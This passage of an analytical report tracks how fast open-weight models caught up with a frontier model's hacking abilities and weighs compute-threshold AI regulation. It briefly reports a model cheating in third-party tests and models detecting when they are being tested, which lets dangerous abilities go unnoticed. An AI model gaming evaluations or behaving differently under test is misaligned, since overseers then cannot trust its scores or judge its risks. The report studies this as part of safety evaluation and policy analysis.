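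In July, the analyst scaling01 extended trend lines for general ability and estimated that a match for Mythos would come 8.6 to 11 months after its announcement, which means late December 2026 at the earliest.

ChinaTalk's staff considered whether the first Chinese model to match Claude Mythos would be released openly. Jordan Schneider gave a 20% chance to an open release with little state interference, 65% to ministries and trusted companies getting access first, and 15% to the state keeping the model for itself. Two colleagues put the chance of an open release at 45% and 35%.

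Two simple calculations are useful for comparison. The first assumes that the lag stays the same. In July AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in hacking, which would put an open equal to Mythos Preview between 7 August and 7 November. The second adds the size of the jump. If open models stay four to seven months behind the old trend, and Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of it, the wait should be:

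7 + 4 = 11 months, to 7 + 7 = 14 months

That would mean March to June 2027. The second calculation looks more careful, since a bigger jump should take longer to copy, and AISI warned that its result didn't predict whether open models would reproduce the jump.

### June and July: not yet

The first reports of a match were premature. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June, and Cyber Security News' *China’s New Zhipu AI Reportedly Matches Claude Mythos in Vulnerability Detection* described it as level with Mythos on certain tasks in finding vulnerabilities, the skill in which Mythos had the least clear lead.

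GLM-5.2 was far behind on exploits. CAISI tested this with ExploitBench, a set of 41 real vulnerabilities in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. The model gets a description of each vulnerability and earns partial credit for each stage of control it gains, up to 16. CAISI's other hacking test has 285 difficult security puzzles. The scores are percentages.

| Model | ExploitBench | Security puzzles |
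|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2 | 65.6 |

CAISI put GLM-5.2's overall hacking ability level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reached a similar answer using two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from some that a data analyst might solve to others that need ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 at all four difficulty levels.

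The other test was The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The four-to-seven-month estimate is based on these results and is down from six to ten months in AISI's unpublished 2025 tests.

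The gap has less clearly narrowed for long attacks than for short tasks. AISI calls its network results weaker evidence because it has only a few networks. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the other open model it tested, did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier even at release. A model that stops halfway through an attack may lack the ability to follow a long plan rather than any particular hacking skill.

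Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July and also fell well short. On ExploitBench it never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, which is the most serious result. NIST, the American standards agency that includes CAISI, reports that the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives K3's overall score as 32.2%, compared with 76.2% for the leading American models.

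### GLM-5.3 and the disagreement over exploits

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai trained the model specifically for security work by letting it practise in controlled environments, and delayed publishing the weights for two weeks while selected partners tested it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives the model's size as 320 billion weights, about a ninth of Kimi K3's.

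In Z.ai's own results, GLM-5.3 appeared to match Mythos. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) lists its score on CyberGym as 84.5%, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5. CyberGym tests whether models can trigger each of 1,507 known software vulnerabilities from a description. The narrow lead means little, because Epoch AI suspects that the best models have already reached the highest score the test allows. GLM-5.3's 54.4% on ExploitBench is more informative. It is two and a half times what CAISI measured for GLM-5.2 two months earlier and just below CAISI's figure for Mythos Preview, although Z.ai ran the test itself and may have set it up differently than CAISI did.

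Anthropic then tested GLM-5.3 and largely agreed. Fasano and colleagues compared its ability to build complete exploits to that of Mythos Preview, and wrote of similarly capable models that "those models have now arrived". Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, gives the numbers: GLM-5.3 built a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56. Both succeeded about 13% of the time. If the attempts were independent, the standard deviation of the difference between the two counts would be:

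√(2 × 410 × 0.13 × 0.87) ≈ 10

A difference of six could therefore easily be chance. As a competitor, Anthropic had reasons both to make GLM-5.3 sound dangerous and to avoid admitting that its own most famous model had lost its lead in under five months. Fasano and colleagues add that on 17 September CAISI had called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

Two later measurements are less favorable to GLM-5.3. It completed three of the security firm Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an open model but still behind the leaders. Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2% of all runs on Irregular's benchmark of this kind. If the scenarios were the same, GLM-5.3's rate could be at most 23% (3 ÷ 13), even if it solved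 those three every time. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes rule-breaking in separate tests by Irregular, so scores that nobody has checked for cheating call for some caution.

In October, Epoch AI found GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the frontier on its combined hacking score. Counting back from August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. This finding is probably compatible with Anthropic's result, though it seems to contradict it. The frontier rose so steeply in April that a model just below Mythos Preview in ability would still be compared with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which date from February, and so could be measured as more than six months behind.

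### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the long attacks

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October and published the weights on 4 November. The company said it had reduced the model's offensive abilities before releasing it, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the reduction targeted the model's ability to write working exploits.

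AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on three new simulated networks with better security than the old ones (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes the networks. Doing Life is a small company network with antivirus software on every machine, and the model starts inside it. In Doing Life Advanced, the model starts outside with no password, and the machines have the latest updates. Zero Energy has no deliberate weaknesses, and security reviewers knew of no way in.

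| Network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life (23 steps) | Completed 3 of 10 attempts, reaching step 20 on average | Completed 2 of 10, reaching step 19 on average |
| Doing Life Advanced (23 steps) | Completed 1 of 10 | Completed 0 of 10, reaching step 21 at best |
| Zero Energy | Completed 0 of 12 | Completed 0 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few to rank the models. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%, so K3.1 Pro may be somewhat worse than Mythos 5 or somewhat better. The average number of steps, which uses more of the data, was also nearly equal. Faisal puts the cost of each successful K3.1 Pro run at about $42. If failed attempts cost the same, total spending per success was about $140 on the first network and $420 on the second.

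The networks were easier to attack than a real target because no human or automated defenders responded and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also didn't test exploit-building, so its result doesn't show whether Moonshot succeeded in reducing that ability. Even if Moonshot did, someone with the weights could try to train it back in.

In July, K3 had completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones. K3.1 Pro came out three months later and uses the same base model. Maier writes that it differs mainly in its later training, for which Moonshot used much more reinforcement learning. GLM-5.3, which is much smaller than K3, also improved through specialised practice. The jump was probably so quick to copy because followers didn't need a much bigger model or a new initial training run, which are what a chip shortage makes hardest.

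### The forecasts scored

The date of the match depends on which Mythos is the target, which skill counts, and whether a follower's model arrives when the service opens or when the weights come out:

| Target and skill | First known open model to match it | Months to service | Months to weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, exploits | GLM-5.3, roughly | 4.2 | about 4.7 |
| Mythos Preview, long attacks | Kimi K3.1 Pro, at the latest | 6.6 | 6.9 |
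| Mythos 5, exploits | None by early December | about 6 so far | about 6 so far |
| Mythos 5, long attacks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4.5 | 4.9 |

The second row depends on the assumption that a model equal to Mythos 5 is at least equal to the slightly weaker Mythos Preview. Irregular's result makes it doubtful that GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview on long attacks any sooner.

The verdicts below use the three definitions under which a match has happened.

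| Who and when | Prediction or claim | Mythos Preview, exploits (August) | Mythos Preview, long attacks (October) | Mythos 5, long attacks (October) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Other models will eventually have the ability | About right | About right | About right |
| Amodei, May 2026 | China is six to 12 months behind | Judged it too hard | About right | Judged it too hard |
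| Tang, June 2026 | China has an equal before the end of the year | About right | About right | About right |
| Hamal, June 2026 | China lacks the chips and data for a competitive frontier model | Judged it too hard | Judged it too hard | Judged it too hard |
| Cyber Security News, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 already matches Mythos on some tasks | Judged it too easy | Judged it too easy | Judged it too easy |
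| AISI's lag carried forward (a baseline, not a forecast) | Four to seven months | About right | About right | About right |
| The same lag plus the size of the jump (a baseline, not a forecast) | 11 to 14 months | Judged it too hard | Judged it too hard | Not calculated |

The verdicts are the same whether the count starts at the launch of the service or the release of the weights, because Z.ai and Moonshot published their weights within about two weeks of launch. They depend more on which skill is compared. Amodei's range was right for matching the April model on long attacks, though only near the lower end of the range, and wrong for matching it on exploits. It was also wrong for Mythos 5, though that comparison is a little unfair because he spoke a month before Mythos 5 came out. The officials' estimates get the same verdicts.

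Tang's forecast has not been proved wrong under any of the three definitions. It was easier to get right than a range, since any date before January would do, and he had inside knowledge of GLM-5.3's development. If the standard is Mythos 5's level at building exploits, his forecast can't be marked wrong until 31 December. Hamal could fairly reply that Mythos was no longer the frontier when Chinese companies matched it. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have both beaten Zero Energy. The claim in the Cyber Security News article was about finding vulnerabilities, and nobody can score it for that skill.

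The forecast based only on the four-to-seven-month lag was more accurate than Amodei's estimate and much more accurate than the calculation that added the jump. Open models made their own jump a few months after the frontier did, but that calculation assumed they would keep improving at the old rate.

Three other forecasts concern something other than the date of a match in hacking:

| Who and when | Prediction | What happened | Verdict |
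|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider in ChinaTalk, July 2026 | 20% chance that China's first equal to Mythos comes out with little interference | Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights after about two weeks | Judged it too hard |
| scaling01, July 2026 | A match in general ability 8.6 to 11 months after the announcement | Not due until late December at the earliest | Cannot be scored |
| AISI, December 2026 | Today's closed frontier is likely to reach open weights during 2027 | Not yet due | Cannot be scored |

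If GLM-5.3 counts as the first model to match Mythos, Schneider's 20% has a Brier score of 0.64, worse than the two colleagues' 0.30 and 0.42. As Schneider expected, Z.ai gave selected partners access first, but for two weeks rather than the months described in the scenario. Applying AISI's own lag of four to seven months makes its forecast more precise. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so a downloadable model would match it between mid-March and mid-June 2027.

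### What the delay was used for

Anthropic's head start, measured to the release of the weights, lasted less than five months for exploits and nearly seven for long attacks. AISI calls such a gap preparation time. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders in Project Glasswing used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Epoch AI found from public records that 21 large organisations reported 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 average, and 262% more in May. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that models of this class had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks.

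It is harder to say how much of this depended on withholding Mythos. Anthropic offered Glasswing's members up to $100 million of free use, and Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found many of the same weaknesses if someone had spent as much on running them. If so, the money and the deadline explain much of the result. Mythos probably still saved time, because it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which weaknesses were serious. The benefit also lasts after a rival catches up, because the vulnerabilities stay fixed.

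Organisations outside Glasswing gained from updates to the software they use only if they installed them. Among AISI's networks, K3.1 Pro sometimes broke into small ones that followed basic security guidance but never into the one without known weaknesses, which gives some idea of who is still exposed. A few months is long enough to fix the most important software, but probably not long enough for every small business to remove its known weaknesses.

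Serious attacks would be the clearest sign that the time was too short. According to Blanco, Nathan Lambert noted on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its weights came out, and thought this weakened the case for banning open models. It was too early to tell, because victims often discover a break-in late and may not learn which model the attacker used.

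The law and security site Lawfare published a broader objection, that keeping such models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle" and governments should prepare for everyone having Mythos 5's abilities on a desktop computer. Events in 2026 support the advice to prepare, since withholding the model kept its abilities from others for months rather than years. But a desktop with those abilities is still some way off. Even GLM-5.3, which is far smaller than K3.1 Pro, needs 160 GB of memory at 4 bits per weight, five times what the best gaming card has.

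## Do rules based on training compute rest on sound assumptions about replication?

Anthropic made its own decision to withhold Mythos. Lawmakers who want a say in such decisions have to define which models they mean, and most have used a compute threshold. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. But setting a threshold also means predicting who will be able to build dangerous models and how much compute they will need.

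### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and so belongs in this class, if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross this threshold, which may be before training ends. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block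 market access* (2026).

California's law has applied since 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The developer of such a model must publish a short report when releasing it and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

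New York's RAISE Act began with a broader definition. The original text, published by the New York State Senate, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train, as well as any model distilled from one of these using more than $5 million of computing. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that amendments signed on 27 March 2026 removed the distillation clause and the $100 million test, leaving a definition almost identical to California's.

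| Rule | Line (operations) | Status in December 2026 | Can it cover a model below the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | In force | Yes, because of its capabilities or impact |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force | No |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No, since the amendments |
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | 10²⁶ | President Trump rescinded it in January 2025 | No longer applies |

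### Does compute track capability?

Among models built with similar methods, those trained with more compute tend to be more capable. In Ho and colleagues' formula, ten times the compute is equivalent to about eight months of progress at the frontier. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that using more compute in initial training still improves models.

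Compute and capability are much less closely related across developers. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, or 40% of the EU's threshold. Even if the true figure were double that, R1 would fall below the threshold. OpenAI's o1, which R1 roughly matched, took four times the threshold by Epoch's more speculative estimate. xAI's Grok 3 took about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations and scored slightly lower than R1, yet a rule based only on compute would have put duties on xAI for Grok 3 and none on DeepSeek for R1.

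This is partly because developers increasingly improve models after initial training, as Bengio and colleagues report. The laws count most of that work, because fine-tuning and reinforcement learning go into the total. But they don't count the computing a model uses to answer questions, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). In the paper's hypothetical example, a capability might take 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but a hundredth of that, 10²⁴, in one that reasons at length or makes many attempts. Saving on training this way makes each answer more expensive, which matters a great deal to a company with millions of customers but very little to someone who needs one working exploit.

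### Can only a few developers cross the line?

Supporters say that compute thresholds burden hardly anyone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a few companies can do frontier training runs now or in the coming years, and only once or twice a year.

The assumption that few companies can afford to cross the threshold may hold for California's, set at 10²⁶ operations, but it soon failed for the EU's, set at 10²⁵. At $2 per chip-hour, the final training run cost about $16 million per 10²⁵ operations for Llama 3.1 405B and about $17 million for DeepSeek V3. A well-funded start-up can afford that, and Mistral AI crossed the EU's threshold 15 months after its founding. Crossing California's would cost about $165 million at the same rate, which is still too much for most companies.

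GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first known model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch AI had identified more than 30 such models by June 2025. Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models were likely to pass that threshold in the coming months. The number of developers is smaller because several have more than one such model.

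*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, gives the most detailed forecast. It predicts, with 90% confidence in each range, that 103 to 306 models will be above the EU's line of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶. About 30 models were above the EU's line in June 2025, so reaching 103 would take fewer than two new models a month. Epoch AI had counted about two a month in 2024, so even a modest increase in that rate would bring the total well into the forecast range.

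Epoch AI projected about ten models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Outsiders can't properly check the first figure because the leading companies rarely publish their training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that neither the EU nor the American order had set up an independent technical way to verify the totals developers report or to detect undisclosed training runs.

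### Does a capability stay above the line long enough to matter?

Suppose a capability first appears in a model that took C operations to train, and the compute needed for it halves every h months. The cheapest way of reaching it stays above a line L for:

months above the line = h × log₂(C ÷ L)

With a halving time of eight months, the compute needed falls from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ in 8 × log₂(10), or about 27 months. Estimates of the rate differ enough to change the answer several times over:

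| Estimate | Fall in compute per year | Months from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.57× | 61 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 (halving every eight months) | about 2.8× | 27 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 15 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 10× | 12 |
| Scher, 2025 | 20× | 9 |

California's threshold leaves no such margin for a capability that first takes just over 10²⁶ operations, because almost any improvement in methods would bring the compute required below the threshold.

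Models trained with less compute than the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations have already matched two capabilities that first appeared above it, and the formula was wrong about the timing of both. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so with an eight-month halving time, a model below the threshold should have matched it after eight months. Google's Gemma 2 did so on two measures after about 15 months, with roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, at 7.8 × 10²⁴, was clearly better than GPT-4 three months later. For o1, at four times the threshold, the formula gives 16 months, but R1 arrived less than seven weeks after o1's full release. The o1 case is more worrying because reasoning models were new then, and regulators most need to catch new kinds of capability.

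California's line has probably failed to cover a dangerous capability too. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which built working exploits about as often as Mythos Preview, has 320 billion weights. Even if it used all of them on every token, reaching the line would take:

10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 320 billion) ≈ 52 trillion tokens

DeepSeek V3 was trained on fewer than 15 trillion tokens. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 on long attacks, uses 104 billion weights for each token, so it would cross the EU's threshold after 16 trillion training tokens and California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations after 160 trillion. It is therefore probably above the EU's threshold and below California's. These calculations leave out the attempts that a model generates during reinforcement learning, which could add a lot of compute, but GLM-5.3 would have to be very unusual to reach 10²⁶.

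The California Legislature wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law. GLM-5.3 appeared less than 11 months after the governor signed the bill.

### Is training a better point of control than use?

Ben Cottier thought these rules rest on sound assumptions, because developers have to pay for training up front. Özcan and colleagues also point out that nobody can recall weights after their release, so training is the last stage at which a government can be sure of having any influence. The AI Act's early notification requirement fits this reasoning, as does Andrš's (2026) argument in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may apply even to models a company never releases.

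The laws use training compute mostly to determine who has to publish and report, and they do little to control training itself. A company in California may train any model it likes, and most of its obligations to the public apply when it releases the model. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. New York originally banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Cooley notes that the amendments removed the ban.

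Controlling use is even harder. Each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro in the British tests cost about $42 of computing, so no limit on computing could distinguish an attack from an ordinary customer's programming job. A hosting company can refuse suspicious customers, but it can't stop an attacker who runs the model on their own server.

Published weights also weaken the case for controlling development, because modifying a model takes little compute. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the changes use more than a third of the original training compute. For a model at the EU's threshold, that is 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, as much as DeepSeek used to train V3. Someone trying to restore the hacking skills that Moonshot removed from K3.1 Pro would probably need far less.

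### Who meets new dangers first?

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explained in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) why thresholds might still direct attention to the right companies. They distinguished two effects of cheaper training: more developers can afford a given capability (the access effect), and every developer, including the richest, gets a better model for the same money (the performance effect).

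Suppose a leader can use 10²⁶ operations for training and a follower can use 10²⁴. If better methods make each operation ten times as useful, the follower can build what used to take 10²⁵ operations, and the leader can build what would have taken 10²⁷. After another tenfold improvement, the follower reaches the leader's original level, while the leader reaches the equivalent of 10²⁸. If a dangerous capability first appears at the equivalent of 10²⁷, the leader reaches it after the first improvement, when the follower is still a hundredfold short.

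Pilz, Heim and Brown concluded that governments should watch the largest developers for new dangers and use the time before others catch up to prepare. Mythos fits this well, because Anthropic, one of the biggest spenders, found the new hacking ability first. No follower is known to have reached a dangerous capability before the leaders did. Their model predicts less reliably how long the lead lasts, because a smaller developer can concentrate on a single skill, as Z.ai did.

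Whether the leader's extra performance matters depends on the danger. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate on a test with a maximum score takes about 90 times as much training compute. A leader could use that much to go from 98% to 99%, but the improvement would make little difference to someone who only needs a model that usually works. A rule about dangers that require only such a model has to cover more and more developers as those with small budgets catch up. For abilities without a maximum, a high compute threshold may remain a reasonable way to find the few developers that matter.

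### A filter that misses some models

The best-known case against compute thresholds is *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) by Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere. Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that nobody can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Smaller models kept overtaking larger ones. For example, Llama 3 8B, from April 2024, outperformed Falcon 180B, from the previous September, with about a fifth of the training compute. Hooker concluded that the thresholds governments had designed would probably fail to reduce risk.

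People who want strict limits also disagree about where the danger starts. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them would ban training above a specific amount of compute, and their limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a factor of a thousand.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) without disputing that compute is an imperfect measure of risk. They argued that regulators should use it only as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, and should base any safety measures on that examination. Compute suits this purpose because a developer can calculate it early and with little effort, and because it generally rises with capability. They also wanted regulators to update the thresholds and add other measures over time. The Commission takes much the same view. In its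 guidelines, it calls compute "an imperfect proxy" but the most suitable one at present, and it lets a developer argue that a model above the threshold isn't among the most advanced.

This defence deals well with false alarms, because the developer of a harmless model that crosses the threshold only has to do some paperwork and perhaps some tests. It is much less convincing for models that the filter misses, because nobody examines them. The EU has another way to cover those models, so R1's low compute alone wouldn't have prevented the Commission from regulating it. California and New York have no such alternative, so Hooker's objection applies almost fully to their rules.

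| Who and when | Prediction or assumption | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU legislators (implied by the 10²⁵ line) | Only the most advanced models cross it | More than 30 had by June 2025 | Judged it too hard |
| *Domestic frontier AI regulation*, July 2025 | Only a few companies can do frontier runs in the coming years | It gave no number, and companies rarely disclose their runs | Cannot be scored |
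| Epoch AI, 2025 | About ten models above 10²⁶ by 2026 | Most of the leading companies' totals are secret | Cannot be scored |
| Kumar and Manning, 2025 | 103–306 models above 10²⁵ and 45–148 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028 | Not yet due | Cannot be scored |
| Eight-month halving, applied to GPT-4 (a baseline, not a forecast) | A match below the EU's line after eight months | About 15 months | Judged it too easy |
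| Eight-month halving, applied to o1 (a baseline, not a forecast) | A match below the EU's line after 16 months | Less than two months | Judged it too hard |
| Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023 | The largest developers tend to reach new capabilities first | Anthropic did with Mythos, and no follower is known to have reached a dangerous one first | About right |
| Hooker, 2024 | Thresholds are likely to fail to reduce risk | They would have missed R1, but nobody has measured their effect on risk | Cannot be scored |

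### What could replace a fixed line?

Three models are useful for testing the alternatives. A good rule should probably cover R1 and GLM-5.3 but not s1-32B, which a small team trained for $21 by distilling Gemini.

| Rule | R1 | GLM-5.3 | s1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁵ operations | Not covered | Unclear | Not covered |
| More than 10²⁶ operations | Not covered | Probably not covered | Not covered |
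| More than 10²⁴ operations | Covered | Probably covered | Covered, if Alibaba's training of the base model counts |
| Developer's revenue above $500 million | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| As capable as the most advanced models | Covered for mathematics and science | Arguable | Not covered |
| Distilled from a frontier model, with computing costs above $5 million | Only with proof of distillation | Only with proof of distillation | Not covered |

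Some proposals would raise the compute thresholds, and others would lower them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites advice to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ operations and review it periodically. That would apply the rules to fewer companies, but a given capability would fall outside them sooner. Keeping that capability under the rules requires lowering the threshold instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and monitor it from 10²², which 16 H100 chips can perform in about a week. By its count, 50 to 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. Monitoring from 10²² would cover universities and small start-ups as well as the big AI companies.

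A threshold could also rise automatically with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning estimated that a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far would capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year until 2028. That would keep the regulator's workload manageable, but a developer planning a training run couldn't be sure what the threshold would be when the run finished. R1 would also have been far below such a threshold.

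Lawmakers have been slow to make even simple changes. The Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law, a feature of the Act that *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) praises. A Commission note from February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but the text had not changed by late July. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, but it can only advise the Legislature. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let a new state body set the threshold from 2027, according to the California State Assembly's *SB 1047* analysis.

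**Company size.** Revenue is easy to check, and a revenue test spares universities and start-ups. On its own, it could also cover everything a large company builds, however little compute a particular model took. California and New York combine it with a compute threshold, so the strictest duties apply to fewer companies. Legislators raised the revenue threshold in SB 53 to answer opponents' concerns, according to the California State Assembly. Revenue is also a poor guide to danger when a company gives its best models away, as DeepSeek and Z.ai do.

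**Capability tests.** A rule based on what a model can do would address the actual concern most directly. Even *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says its drafters would have preferred one. But tests come after training, and their results can seem to disagree, as they did for GLM-5.3's hacking ability. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so developers can miss dangerous abilities. Testing also requires staff, and *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers began.

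Another weakness of the EU's capability test is that a model must match the most advanced ones to qualify, and that level will rise over time, according to the Commission's guidelines. A model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview might qualify in 2026 but not in 2028, although it would be just as useful to a criminal. A test for dangerous abilities needs a fixed standard, such as completing a particular simulated attack, and someone has to decide which abilities the test should cover.

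**Counting the teacher's compute.** The Commission's guidelines leave out the compute used to train the teacher in distillation. They do count the computing used to generate training data that isn't public, including any answers the developer throws away, but this adds very little. Anthropic's accusation against MiniMax implies at most about 325 billion tokens of Claude's output. If Claude used a trillion weights for each token, which is a deliberately high guess, generating them would take:

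2 × 1 trillion × 325 billion = 6.5 × 10²³ operations

That is 6.5% of the EU's threshold. If the teacher's training counted too, a student's total would include all the compute used to train the frontier model, and the threshold would cover models that got much of their ability from training that someone else paid for. It would also cover s1-32B and thousands of hobbyists' models, unless the law set a minimum cost, as the first version of New York's law did. That minimum was $5 million, slightly less than the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported for V3.

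Proof is a bigger problem, because a student model's developer usually can't find out how much compute went into training a closed teacher model, and companies accused of secret distillation have good reason to deny it. New York dropped its clause before anyone had to enforce it, so there is no evidence of how well it would have worked.

If capabilities will spread regardless of the law, governments can at least use the delay to strengthen defences, as Project Glasswing did for software. This works even when a developer who replicates the capability is in a country that ignores the rules, and even after someone publishes the weights. But someone has to fund this work quickly. Software is also unusually easy to repair, because a company can send a fix to every customer in a day. A few months' delay would help much less against a model that helped people make biological weapons, since vaccines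 and protective equipment take far longer to develop and distribute.
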